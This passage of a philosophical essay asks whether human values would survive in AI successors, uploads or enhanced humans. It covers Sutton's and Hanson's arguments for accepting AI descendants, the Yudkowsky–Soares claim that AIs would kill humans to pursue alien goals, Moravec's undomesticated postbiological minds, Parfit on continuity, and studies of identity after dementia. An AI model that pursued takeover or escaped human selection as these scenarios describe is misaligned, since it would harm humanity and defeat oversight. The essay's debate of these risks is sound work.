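Sutton does approve, or at least encourages people to. He sees a transition from things that replicate to things that somebody designs. Parents can make intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, while the makers of an AI would understand it and could therefore change it. He counts this transition as one of four great stages of the universe, along with the formation of stars, the formation of planets and the origin of life. He says it is "our choice" whether to regard the designed minds as offspring to be proud of or as strangers who should horrify us.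 He finds it odd that such a strongly held attitude could be a choice.

A couple who adopt a boy become his parents by choosing to, and from then on they have duties to him and share in his successes. Humanity could perhaps adopt its machines in the same way. But adoption alone doesn't give the boy his parents' religion or their love of sailing. Similarly, if people declared Clippy, an AI that makes paperclips, a member of the family, their relationship to it would change, but it would still make paperclips.

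Patel objected that Nazis were human too. If we learned that the next generation would be Nazis, we'd be very concerned about handing them power, even though they'd be our own grandchildren. So kinship, whether biological or chosen, can't settle whether we should hand over power.

Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls the nation states or the atom bombs, so they would be losing less than they imagine. He said that how people feel about change depends on how good they think the present is, and he thinks it is pretty bad. He warned against the feeling that things should always go our way because we were here first. He also argued that people who insist on directing the whole future will come into conflict with others who want a different one, so it is better to work on local goals such as one's own family.

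These are good reasons for modesty about how far present people are entitled to control the future, but someone could accept them all and still think that a Nazi future would have lost much of what was worth keeping. Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change from something bad, and that a Russian asked to support it in the 1900s should have wanted to know what kind of change it would be. He suggested treating AIs as sensible parents treat children, by trying to make them honest and unwilling to do harm but not planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach, and then proposed one, that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. That condition is attractive, but a being could descend from us and still ignore it.

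### Whether fear of AI condemns all descendants

A defender of descent can also criticize the opposing view. Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The first three steps below follow his paraphrase of their argument, and he added the last two.

1. Natural selection or training shapes a mind in one setting, and knowing this tells us very little about what the mind will want in another. Nobody would have predicted ice cream or contraception from human evolution.
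2. Minds that feel joy, or embody value in any other way, are rare, so no such process is likely to produce one.
3. AIs will therefore come to want things that are worthless to us, and will kill us to get them once they can.
4. Selection and training will change our human descendants too, and they will eventually be far more powerful than the people who resemble us.
5. By the same reasoning, those descendants will also be joyless, worthless and murderous.

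Hanson thinks an argument with this conclusion must contain a mistake. He doubts that joy is rare, that past training allows no predictions, and that people can influence AIs only at the start. People may spend a long period responding to what AIs do and rewarding the behaviour they like.

The fourth step needs the most support, which Hanson gives elsewhere. In Overcoming Bias' *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that culture can shape people in very many ways, and that cultures have changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, roughly as fast as technology and the economy. He expects the rate of cultural change will probably rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. He also thinks reflection has had little to do with past changes. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says values usually change at the end of a fight between factions, and the winners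 then tell everybody why they should be happy about the result. Surveys can measure some of this change, but only over recent decades.

Some critics told Hanson that AIs would change faster than people. He replied that human culture should soon change quickly too, and that he saw no reason to measure time in years rather than in the events the creatures live through. Others told him that human desires are much less pliable than those of AIs, and he replied that culture makes us quite pliable too. His readers disagreed about whether desires are predictable. Falk Lieder thought a taste for ice cream was foreseeable, because evolution gives animals rough detectors for useful things like rich food, and new products can trigger them. Erich Grunewald answered that this would not have led anyone to expect poetry, chess or monasteries.

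One of Hanson's readers pointed out a plainer difference between the two cases, which is that all humans die in the AI scenario. Hanson had already conceded that ordinary change would give older minds more hope of a peaceful retirement, though he thought this far from assured. Whether people survive matters a great deal, but killing them is a separate harm from losing their values. A gentle successor could look after the last humans until they died of old age, then replace their whole culture with something they would have found pointless.

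Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, doubts that AIs will be as similar to us as Hanson expects. Developers may train an AI to fit into the human economy, but that doesn't mean its values are like ours. And laws that restrain AIs while people hold the power might not restrain them once the AIs hold most of it.

Carlsmith then accepts Hanson's history for the sake of argument. Suppose that even without AI, human values would drift until our descendants created a world we would consider worthless, even after fully understanding it and thinking it over. This would hardly reassure someone who cares about the future, since it adds a worry about human descendants to her worry about AI. If Hanson is right that the two are in the same position, she can relax about both or worry about both, and his argument gives no reason to prefer either. Carlsmith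 thinks the natural response is to want more influence over future values, though that prospect makes him uneasy too.

Hanson thinks it is unfair to shape our descendants' values, since they should be free to choose what they become, as we were. Carlsmith answers by imagining a boulder rolling towards a button that would create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Somebody diverts the boulder to another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. Nobody has brainwashed Sally or overridden her choices, because she never existed. This seems right for beings who do not exist yet, although it would not excuse rewriting Sally's mind if she already existed.

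### What the ancient Greeks would say

Hanson also argues, persuasively to many people, that we shouldn't try to fix our successors' values, because we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't manage to fix ours. But almost any being is glad of the process that gave it its values. Carlsmith imagines a future full of creatures that want to maximise suffering. They would be grateful that we left them alone, but their gratitude would give us no reason to think we had done well.

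He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks would, after reflection, be glad that they had not made our values more Greek. If someone explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might come to agree, in which case preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Much of what looks like the loss of old values might then be their correction, and the record of change would be less alarming than Hanson makes it sound.

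Mowshowitz thinks that most people from the past would endorse most of our values in this way, including the rejection of slavery. In a third conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson guesses that Plato would be disoriented at first but find our world ordinary after a decade. Hanson lists things that would continue to trouble such visitors, including the neglect of their gods, disrespect for elders and family lineage, promiscuity, self-indulgence, and the way we command and destroy nature.

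Nobody can run the test, and people's guesses about the result are probably influenced by their own values. Abolition is the favourite example partly because everyone in the debate already agrees about it. It is harder to say whether Aristotle, after careful thought, would approve of how rarely we visit our parents. Plato's decade is also weak evidence, since people can get used to nearly anything, and the contented convert got used to her new loyalties in much less time. Still, there is a difference between showing Aristotle an argument he could always have understood and leaving him in a modern city until he gets used to it.

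Hanson's view gets little support even if the Greeks would have approved of our values on reflection. In that case, our values deserve some credit as heirs of theirs, but the credit comes from that approval rather than from descent alone. If the Greeks would have been horrified even on reflection, descent is all we can point to, and a Greek who cared about the future would have had good reason to try to change it.

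### What competition would leave in place

The successors would probably keep changing and competing with one another, though the arguments so far have treated them as fixed. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) describes a possible future in which humans stay on Earth and live off taxes on automated companies, whose software contains laws that keep them obedient. Anyone who wants to become more than human has to leave for space and give up legal standing as a person. There, these former humans mix with companies whose parent firms have failed. The former humans never had built-in laws, and the companies' laws rarely apply to the situations they encounter in space. The companies also alter themselves without human voters to direct them.

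Both kinds redesign themselves by conscious planning, but Moravec still expects natural selection to determine which survive, because nobody can foresee the behaviour of beings more complicated than themselves. Those who make big mistakes perish, and their neighbours reuse the material. To stay intact through repeated redesign, each may keep a "constitution" of general principles that it rarely alters. But constitutions will sometimes change, by accident or through deliberate study, and beings with more effective versions will slowly spread. The constitutions therefore evolve too, and become "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world".

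This is value drift, but Moravec is fairly cheerful about it. He expects the former humans to remain decent, asking "why choose to become a psychopath?", and thinks a good reputation would be valuable among immortals who can remember billions of others. This is some reason to expect honest dealing to last, but much less reason to expect the same of values that bring no advantage. In Moravec's outer solar system, Ruth might be eaten because of the time she spends sitting with a dying stranger, and she gains no reputation from it because nobody else knows about the stranger.

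A patient competitor could behave as ruthlessly as everyone else for now, gather resources, and later use them for what it values. This works only if its later versions keep its values, and making sure of that takes effort. Suppose two lineages start out equal in number. One doubles every generation and doesn't care what its successors want. The other uses a tenth of its capacity to check that its successors still share its values, so it grows by a factor of only 1.8. After twenty generations the careful lineage makes up about 11 per cent of the total, and after fifty about half of one per cent. These figures are invented, and a careful lineage might do better by avoiding disasters. But if checking slows growth more than it helps, even a small difference is enough to ruin the plan.

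Hanson doubts that competition would wipe out our inheritance. In Lantz's paraphrase, he points out that evolution often has more than one stable outcome, and then the starting point matters. Cities stay where they were founded, and people keep using the human and computer languages they inherited. Mowshowitz objects that stronger pressure makes things more alike. Hanson replies that our sunlit planet filled up with millions of kinds of organisms, when one might have expected a single best one floating on the water. He also thinks that laughter, love and law exist because they are useful, so some version of them should last.

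He may well be right that something would last. But cities stay put because they are hard to move, and our successors might keep the base-ten number system for a million years for the same reason. The features that are hardest to replace needn't be the ones people care about most. It also matters who does the selecting. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, whom one of Hanson's readers quotes at length, compares AIs with dogs. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, as wild animals do, yet most are friendly because breeders want them that way. Boudry thinks AI is still domesticated in this sense while people decide which systems to develop and release. Moravec's companies stop being domesticated once nobody on Earth is choosing among them.

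Descent from humans becomes less informative about a mind's values as minds mix. In *After Life*, Moravec expects minds to trade memories and skills until each remembers mostly other people's experiences, and he would add the minds of dolphins, elephants and perhaps giant squid. Suppose Ruth contributes a thousandth of each of ten million such minds. All ten million would be her descendants, but perhaps none would sit with a dying patient.

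### Whether descent is still necessary

A being can descend from us, then, and have none of our values. But descent might still be necessary for our values to survive. Suppose a fire destroys the only copy of a poem, and centuries later someone on another planet happens to write the same words. The poem exists again, but it did not survive the fire. By the same reasoning, the stranger who shares our values is not a case of our values surviving.

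This seems right as a point about the word "survive", but it is less clear how much should depend on it. If the last human beings had to leave the galaxy either to Clippy or to the stranger, nearly all of them would choose the stranger, despite having no connection to it. They might regret that no one would remember them, but what they cared about, such as friends being loyal to one another, would continue. People who value friendship usually want it to exist, and only some of them also want the friends to be their relatives.

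For our values to survive in a successor, it seems that the successor must hold them because we held them. Suppose, changing the stranger's story a little, that its ancestors were cruel until they found a human library, read the novels and slowly came to live differently. They have no human DNA and no human designer, yet it is natural to say that our values survived in them, because they learned those values from us. Now suppose that a fault in Clippy's circuits turns it into a loyal and truthful friend by chance, with no influence from human example. Clippy descends from us and its values match ours, but the match is as accidental as the second poem. The readers therefore have a better claim to be our heirs than the repaired robot does.

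Descent is therefore plausible as half of a criterion, provided that it runs through the values themselves and includes teaching as well as birth and design. The other half has to concern what the successors care about, because a value can help cause something quite unlike it. For example, the incomprehensible advanced self reports that love and curiosity led to its present activity. That may be true, with curiosity motivating every step, even if nothing we would recognise as love or curiosity remains in it.

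## Whether psychological continuity is enough

A line of descent can run through genes, blueprints or accidents without preserving what anyone cared about. Psychological continuity looks much more likely to preserve a person's values, because it includes continuity of character and her values are part of her character. Many people who hope to become uploads already use psychological continuity as their test of survival.

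### Connectedness and continuity

Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) starts from direct relations between a mind at two different times, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same lasting trait. Connectedness means that these direct relations hold, and it comes in degrees. Continuity means that a chain of them links the two times. A woman who can't remember a certain day last March has no direct memory connection with it, but she still has continuity of memory with it if, on every day since, she remembered the day before.

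In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) set a rough threshold for strong connectedness. A mind is strongly connected to its self of a day earlier if it keeps at least half as many direct psychological connections as nearly every actual person keeps over a day. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Parfit could not define being the same person by strong connectedness alone, because if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Strong connectedness may not carry over in this way. Parfit took himself to be the same person he had been twenty years earlier, though he was no longer strongly connected to that earlier self.

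A very simple hypothetical mind has only four features and normally keeps all four from one day to the next. Two neighbouring selves are strongly connected if they share at least two features.

| Self | Features |
|---|---|
| First | Loves her brother; sits with the dying; remembers nursing school; plans to learn Italian |
| Second | Remembers nursing school; plans to learn Italian; collects puzzles; likes silence |
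| Third | Collects puzzles; likes silence; studies knots; envies a rival |

The first self is strongly connected with the second, and the second with the third, so the first and third are psychologically continuous even though they share nothing.

In this example, the second self has already lost her love for her brother and her care for the dying, but she still counts as strongly connected with the first because a memory and a plan are enough connections. So psychological continuity allows a mind to lose its values gradually over a long chain, or all at once if enough else stays the same. Parfit did not think all connections were equally important. He wrote that he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him an obnoxious character.

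### Why the relation might matter more than identity

Parfit's full test for being the same person adds two conditions to psychological continuity. The continuity must have the right kind of cause, and nobody else may be continuous with the earlier person at the same time. Ralph Weir's *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) uses uploads to explain an odd result of the second condition. If a technician scans Ruth's brain, destroying it in the process, and runs the scan on one computer, then on this test the upload is Ruth. If the technician runs it on two computers, the uploads can't both be Ruth, because they are not the same person as each other, and neither has the better claim. So neither is Ruth, and she has ceased to exist.

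Parfit thought it absurd to regard this kind of duplication as being like death. The first upload has everything it would have had without the second, so if Ruth had reason to welcome one upload, she has no reason to dread two. He concluded that identity is not what matters in survival.

Parfit reached the same conclusion from intermediate cases. Suppose a surgeon replaces half of Ruth's brain with circuits and some of her character changes. If being the same person is only a matter of continuity, somebody has to decide how much is enough. That decision would be partly arbitrary, so it can't be what makes the difference between life and death. Parfit compared people to clubs. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. Anyone who knows this knows everything that happened, whether or not she calls it the same club. Parfit thought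 the psychological relation itself is what matters. According to Weir, he gave it less weight than people usually give their own survival, and even less as the connections weaken.

The puzzle about two uploads doesn't arise for values, since any number of people can hold the same value. If nobody edits the copies, Ruth's concern for the dying has two holders instead of one. But suppose one copy goes back to work on the ward, while the other edits itself step by step until it cares only about knots. Both are psychologically continuous with Ruth, so the criterion doesn't distinguish the copy that kept her values from the copy that lost them, which is the distinction anyone using it would want to make.

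### The young Russian

Parfit also describes an ordinary life in which a man remains psychologically continuous but loses his values. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

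Usually the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. There seem to be exceptions when the recipient's judgement is clouded, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he made a friend promise to keep from him. Parfit supposes that the husband's judgement is unclouded. If his wife still feels bound, she must think she made her promise to somebody else, the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her.

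The husband is psychologically continuous with that young man. He remembers the promise, and his ideals faded over the years without anyone tampering with his brain. The continuity criterion therefore implies that the young man's values have survived in him, but the young man would have said that those values were gone and that he himself no longer existed.

Calling someone a later self can mark a large change, but it doesn't settle whether the change was a loss. A young landowner who despised the peasants might fear becoming a socialist and could ask his wife for the same promise. Parfit also doesn't explain why the Russian's ideals faded. Most readers will side with the young Russian if he later grew greedy, but they may side with the older man if he changed his mind after seeing a neighbour's gift of land end in famine. They would want to know whether the young man would have approved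 of the change on reflection, which is a separate criterion.

Parfit thinks that weaker psychological connections can change what people deserve. In his example, a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty, and he may no longer deserve punishment. If a man's responsibility for what he did at twenty can weaken over seventy years, his authority to say what he valued then can presumably weaken too.

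### Moving a mind to a computer

The faithful upload's memories and character come from the woman's own, but not through the normal cause. Parfit distinguishes three versions of his test by the causes they allow. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which includes the survival of the brain, so the upload fails. The wide version allows any reliable cause and the widest allows any cause, so the upload passes both. Parfit prefers these two versions. He compares such cases with artificial eyes that give a blind man visual experiences matching what is in front of him. Even if this isn't really seeing, it would be just as good.

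Under the wide versions, the contented convert also remains psychologically continuous with her earlier self, as long as the officials' drug changed only her loyalties. She still remembers her career, speaks the same languages and tells the same jokes. Under the narrow version she does not, because direct tampering with the brain breaks continuity of character if it produces a radical and unwanted change. But she may still qualify under the narrow version if the officials used months of persuasion instead, since Parfit counts natural responses to experience among the normal causes of change.

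So none of the three versions reliably accepts the upload and rejects the convert, as most people would want. A mixed rule might do better if it let any reliable cause preserve a trait but only a normal or wanted cause alter one. This would distinguish the upload from the drugged journalist, but it would still accept the father in the small-steps case, because he wanted all two hundred of his edits.

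Whether the upload is the same person as the woman is a different question, and here the method might matter. Weir sets out an argument from Chalmers that begins with gradual replacement. A surgeon replaces 1 per cent of a patient's brain with a circuit that does the same job. The patient surely survives, since otherwise the everyday death of neurons might be killing people without their knowing it. Replacing the next 1 per cent is no different, so she still survives when the whole brain is artificial. The speed should not matter either, so she should also survive if the surgeon replaces everything in minutes or at once. If so, people could survive a scan and copy as well.

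Chalmers also gives the opposite argument. If a technician makes a digital copy of a woman who is still alive, the copy isn't her. Destroying the original afterwards does not seem to turn the copy into her. Destructive uploading only combines these two steps, so she would not survive it.

Weir thinks the first argument proves too much. A person could probably survive having 1 per cent of her brain replaced by a Lego brick, but nobody would infer that she could survive with a brain made of Lego. One could object that circuits, unlike bricks, do the work of the neurons they replace. Weir replies that this difference helps the argument only if we already assume that a person survives when her brain's functions do, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

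The woman's values can survive whichever side is right. With either method, the upload cares about the people she cared about, and does so because she did. If she died in the scanner, that would be terrible for her, but her values would still have a holder. The inference from 1 per cent to 100 per cent is also safer for values, but only because we assume that each circuit leaves everything she thinks and wants unchanged. If each step changed her values a little, the same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that the father still cares whether his children are hungry.

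### Wanting to be the one who wakes up

Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, have a particular reason to care about identity. Weir argues that the usual case for becoming a posthuman, meaning someone changed so much that they are no longer clearly human, depends on two views that can't both be true. His argument can be set out in five steps:

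1. People want to become posthuman because they want to escape death themselves and enjoy a far better life.
2. This makes sense only if a person's own future existence matters a great deal.
3. If being the same person is just a matter of psychological or physical continuity, a person's own future existence doesn't matter in that way.
4. People think they could survive uploading because they think that being the same person is just a matter of such continuity.
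5. The usual reason for wanting the change therefore conflicts with the usual reason for thinking it possible.

The third step, which is Parfit's, is the most disputed. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagines somebody who loves cubes but is indifferent to solids with six square faces. When she learns that they are the same thing, she should start to value solids with six square faces rather than stop valuing cubes. Similarly, people who learn that survival is a kind of continuity should start to value that continuity. Weir responds with the example of somebody who values amethyst because she believes it magically prevents drunkenness. When she learns that it is only violet quartz, she can reasonably value it less.

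The right comparison depends on why a person wanted to survive. Someone who looked forward to next year only because he believed in an indivisible soul is like the owner of the amethyst. But many people want to live to see how their children turn out, and losing a belief in souls needn't undermine that reason. The third step is therefore weaker than Weir suggests. A drawback of Sosa's view, though, is that it makes the second upload a serious loss to the person who is copied.

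The philosopher David Lewis tried to avoid that consequence. He held that if there are going to be two uploads, two people have shared one body all along, and both survive. Parfit replied with a case in which somebody later destroys the second computer. The second person is then dead, even though someone psychologically continuous with her pre-scan self still exists. So wanting to exist is still different from wanting a continuous successor, as Lewis conceded.

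A transhumanist could also drop the first step and no longer insist on being the person who wakes up. Weir finds this unappealing because he has no wish to leave behind replicas of himself that aren't him. He adds that anyone who values continuity for its own sake should prefer the mildest enhancements, because they preserve the most of it.

That is right about someone who values her continuity, but Ruth mainly wants people not to die alone. She might welcome a change that erased her memories of nursing school and her taste in music if it let her sit with a thousand patients at once. The change would break many psychological connections but serve her value very well. Because her aim doesn't require her to survive, she can escape Weir's dilemma, but she also has no need to measure success by continuity.

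### When the enhanced mind is the judge

People usually want a better mind for the sake of things they already care about. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2014) warns that radical enhancement could take those things away. We value Jane Austen's novels for what we learn from them about human beings, and we value the distinctively human ways we relate to the people closest to us. A mind far beyond the human range might value neither, which makes becoming one less attractive to us now.

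John Danaher, an affiliate scholar of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reconstructs how this might happen. People's memories of their own lives are integral to who they are. The brain rebuilds these memories from outlines, using background knowledge and present interests, rather than storing them like recordings. Radical enhancement could change those interests so much that the enhanced person no longer bothers to rebuild the memories. Danaher was proud of having cycled 120 kilometres that morning, but an enhanced Danaher might find the ride as forgettable as a walk in the park. He would still have the information but would no longer care about it, and this would weaken the connections with his old self.

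Agar claims only that this could happen, and that it would be wise to avoid the risk. He also argues that we needn't accept the enhanced person's own verdict. She may be delighted with the change, but she judges it by her new values. Parents may stop an eight-year-old from marrying because she expects to grow up, and her adult self will know better. But an adult who has no plans for radical enhancement needn't defer to an imaginary enhanced self who thinks her marriage worthless. Agar doesn't regard posthumans as inferior. He doesn't regard chimpanzees as inferior either, but given his values it would be a mistake for him to become one.

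Ben Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, accepts part of this but thinks the appeal to human values is unnecessary. A young radical may have good reason to stop herself from becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, even though ruthless capitalists are not inhuman. Her reason depends on how much the value at stake means to her. Davies therefore focuses on close relationships, which many people regard as part of who they are.

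Agar expects radical cognitive enhancement to damage close relationships. If one partner became vastly more intelligent, she might relate to the other as an adult relates to a child. If both did, their interests might diverge. Davies replies that intellect is only one influence on what people enjoy. A woman who loves Bach might move on to music too complex for anyone to imagine today, but she would probably still love music, and so might her enhanced partner. Even very intelligent people enjoy food, travel and sex. Davies concludes that the danger gives many people a reason to hesitate, but that a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

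Davies is less worried about radical anti-ageing treatment. Agar argues that people with centuries ahead of them would have so much to lose that they'd stop driving to the cinema, and would end up cut off from everyone they loved. Davies doubts that people weigh small risks so carefully. His deeper reply is that such a person would still love her partner. He compares her to Petra, who wants to hunt tigers. If Petra learns that it is illegal, she may give up the idea but still wish she could go. If she becomes convinced that it is cruel, she no longer wants to go, and only then has her attitude changed directly. The frightened, ageless woman is like Petra in the first case, and the lonelier she gets, the more she'll want to make the trip she is afraid to take.

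This distinction is useful beyond ageing, because people often mistake a change in behaviour for a change in values. But it has limits. Watson treated conduct as evidence of what people value, and if the woman stayed at home for eight hundred years, her friends could reasonably wonder whether she still cared about them.

Like Bostrom, Russell Blackford points out in *Destiny and Desire* (2021) that people often welcome changes in their values, for instance when they have children or train as doctors. But Blackford admits that future parents and doctors can look at people who have already made those choices, while nobody has yet been radically enhanced. He recommends approaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, with chances to stop and reassess.

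### Arriving by moderate steps

Cian Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, develops a similar idea into a programme. Agar accepts moderate enhancements, which keep people within or close to the present human range. A society could adopt one, wait until it had become normal, and then adopt another. After enough generations, its members would be radically enhanced by our standards, though none of them would have changed radically. To ensure this, Brennan requires each new enhancement to have only a moderate effect on the person who receives it, measured against a baseline taken at age two or later. Some of the accumulated enhancements must therefore come before birth or in early childhood, when a person has few settled values to lose.

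The proposal protects individuals well. A woman born after the fifteenth round has no earlier self whose marriage she now finds dull. But she has no psychological continuity with the people who began the programme, since she doesn't remember their lives or carry out their intentions. Only upbringing and culture link her to them. Someone could extend Parfit's idea by saying that neighbouring generations share most of their values, which forms a chain from the first generation to her. The problem with the three simple selves would then recur on a larger scale, because all of the first generation's values could disappear by the end without any generation losing its own.

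Brennan grants that the radically enhanced may be unable to relate to their unenhanced ancestors, but sees this as a drawback of improving humanity, and relies on each generation's freedom to stop. But each generation will judge the improvement partly by the values it has just acquired. Davies compares endless enhancement to walking along a beach that gets slightly nicer the further one goes. He thinks most people would eventually decide they had gone far enough and sit down. That seems true of walkers who keep the same idea of a nice beach. If the walk also changed what they liked, they might walk past the place they had set out to find.

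Davies notes that a slow change, unlike a sudden one, lets partners influence each other's development. But slowness alone is not enough. Agar points out that people would want to prevent dementia however gradually it came on. Davies describes a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. Over the years their marriage turns into an arrangement for impressing voters, and they look back on their early love as naive. Neither regrets the change, and no step was sudden, but Davies thinks they would have had strong reasons to resist it if they had foreseen it.

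### What the chain leaves out

The father in the small-steps case passes the continuity test just as easily. Suppose his mind has two hundred traits and each weekly edit replaces one. He always shares 199 traits with the man he was the week before, so the two are strongly connected, and the chain of connections is still unbroken when the last of his original traits is replaced.

One repair would be to compare the father with his original self and require at least half of the original traits. Parfit's view that connectedness matters more than continuity gives this some support. The father would then fail from the 101st edit onwards. But nothing special happens at that edit, and many adults would also fail if compared with themselves at fifteen. The test also gives every trait equal weight. If the father lost his love for his children first, he would still pass after another ninety-nine edits.

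A stricter fix would count only the traits that are values. This would catch the loss of his love, if that love were given enough weight. But the test would then be whether the later self has kept enough of the earlier self's values. That is a relaxed form of exact sameness, and it brings back the problem of how to describe and weigh values. The chain would add only the requirement that the later self got those values from the earlier one.

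The stranger with our values is not psychologically continuous with us, however closely the values match, because no chain of memories and intentions connects us. Our values may indeed not have survived in the stranger. But the aliens who learned our values from a human library also have none of our memories and never formed any of our intentions, and our values did survive in them. So values can survive without psychological continuity, and they can also disappear even when it continues.

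A chain of memory still preserves something valuable. After her last edit, Ruth remembers the ward, her patients' names and why she used to stay after her shift. She could explain all of it accurately to anyone who asked. Her account would be very useful to somebody who wanted to restore her old values, but she wouldn't see any reason to help.

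## What studies show about changing values and lost identity

Brain diseases can separate memory from character, much as Ruth's edits did. A man with Alzheimer's disease may forget his wedding and stay as gentle as ever. Frontotemporal dementia, which damages the front and sides of the brain, may leave a man able to remember his wedding but indifferent when his wife cries. Unlike readers of thought experiments, these men's families have to decide whether the person they knew is still there.

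### What relatives notice

Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 people from online support groups for patients' friends and families. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The ALS patients served as a comparison group because the disease mainly destroys control of the muscles. About three-quarters of the respondents described a spouse or partner, and most saw the patient every day.

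Respondents rated the patient's symptoms, such as memory loss, depression and trouble with language, and how much the patient had changed on 64 traits since the disease began. The analysis used 30 of these traits. Half were moral traits, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and half had little connection to morality, such as humour, curiosity and energy. Four questions measured perceived identity. Respondents said whether they still knew who the patient was, how deep the changes went, whether the patient was the same person underneath, and whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

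On a scale from 1 to 5, the average "same person underneath" rating was 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases interfered with daily life about equally, so overall severity doesn't explain the order.

Strohminger and Nichols then fitted a statistical model to estimate how strongly each kind of change predicts a loss of perceived identity when the others stay the same. A coefficient of 0 would mean no connection, and one nearer 1 a stronger connection. Moral change had a coefficient of 0.73 and language problems had 0.15. The coefficients for memory loss (−0.03), depression, trouble with movement and change in non-moral traits were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The model accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in perceived identity.

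Moral change was also the only significant predictor within each of the two dementias. Among the Alzheimer's patients, though, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28, about half the estimate for moral change. With 114 patients, that figure was too uncertain to be statistically significant, but a larger study might well find that memory matters somewhat.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. A wife whose marriage has become miserable may be more likely to call her husband both dishonest and a stranger. Strohminger and Nichols tested a model in which the damaged relationship came first, and it fit less well than the reverse order, which they had proposed. But each respondent answered everything in one survey, so the study can't establish which came first.

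Despite these doubts, the study suggests that families give some psychological connections more weight than others, whereas a simple count of Parfit's connections would weigh them all equally. Even if Ruth recited every patient's name to her brother after her last edit, he would probably still feel that he had lost his sister.

### Losing one trait at a time

Dementia usually causes several symptoms at once, but a thought experiment can remove a single trait. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) had already reported five such experiments with American volunteers. In one, 148 people read about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that he was still Jim. The average was 2.3 if his mind was unchanged, 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 if he lost either his memories of his own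 life or his desires, and 4.8 if he lost his moral conscience.

Another 209 people considered pills that each remove a single trait, and rated how much each pill would change the person taking it, from 0 to 100 per cent.

| What the pill removes | Average change to the person |
|---|---|
| Moral traits | 61% |
| Other personality traits | 52% |
| Desires and preferences | 40% |
| Memories | 39% |
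| Perceptual abilities | 38% |

The average for memories combines very different scores. Removing traumatic memories scored 66 per cent, but removing memories of commuting to work scored only 22. Similarly, losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69 per cent and losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 19, although the mental defect is much the same. Memories seem to matter largely because of the people they connect us with.

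People also judged moral traits more important to identity than other traits when they imagined a soul entering a new body, or imagined meeting a friend again after forty years. In one experiment, 118 people had to choose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. They chose honesty in 89 per cent of the trials that included it, intelligence in 38 per cent and messiness in 6 per cent. Whether they believed in reincarnation made no difference.

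Feldman and Wong (2025) report in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* that they replicated the 2014 findings. Other researchers doubt that morality is as special as it looks. *The Aesthetic Self* reports that a change of taste in music or art can affect perceived identity in a similar way if each participant thinks about only one change. People who score dozens of traits on one page may start ranking them, which would lower the scores for taste. Each reader of Jim's story saw only one change, so ranking can't explain their answers, but none of them read about a change in his taste.

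*Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept* offers a rival explanation, that a feature defines a person to the extent that people think her other features depend on it. On this view, conscience matters because people expect everything else to change with it. This dependence must involve more than affecting a lot of behaviour, because a poor attention span affects nearly everything someone does, yet in the experiment about the old friend it scored 45 per cent, against 71 for having become cruel.

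### Changes for the better

In most of these examples, the moral change was for the worse. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (2015), Kevin Tobia asked whether people were reacting to the size of the change or to its direction. He started from the case of Gage, a railway worker whose friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his brain in 1848. Half of the 140 participants read about a kind Phineas who becomes cruel, and the other half read about a cruel Phineas who becomes kind. On a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person), participants gave the man who became cruel an average rating of 3.26 and the man who became kind an average of 2.61.

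He found the same pattern with Parfit's young Russian. The average rating was 3.63 when the Russian lost the socialist ideals that had led him to promise his land to the peasants, and 2.85 when he started out opposed to socialism and later wanted to give the land away. These differences are modest, and all four averages are on the "same person" side of the scale's midpoint. The direction of a change can also affect what people think someone is entitled to do. In Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, a man whose character has changed after brain surgery asks a laboratory to destroy data about his earlier self. Participants were more willing to let him do so if he had become kind than if he had become cruel.

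What counts as an improvement depends on who is judging. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* describes an earlier study in which Newman, Bloom and Knobe found that people tend to see a change as revealing someone's true self when it fits their own political views. So a socialist and a landowner could read about the same Russian and disagree about whether he had lost his true self or revealed it.

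This makes judgements about identity a poor guide to whether values have survived. The cruel Phineas loved harming people before the accident and helping them after it. He lost his original value, yet participants were more willing to call him the same man than the Phineas who lost his kindness. They seem to have been partly judging whether the change was welcome.

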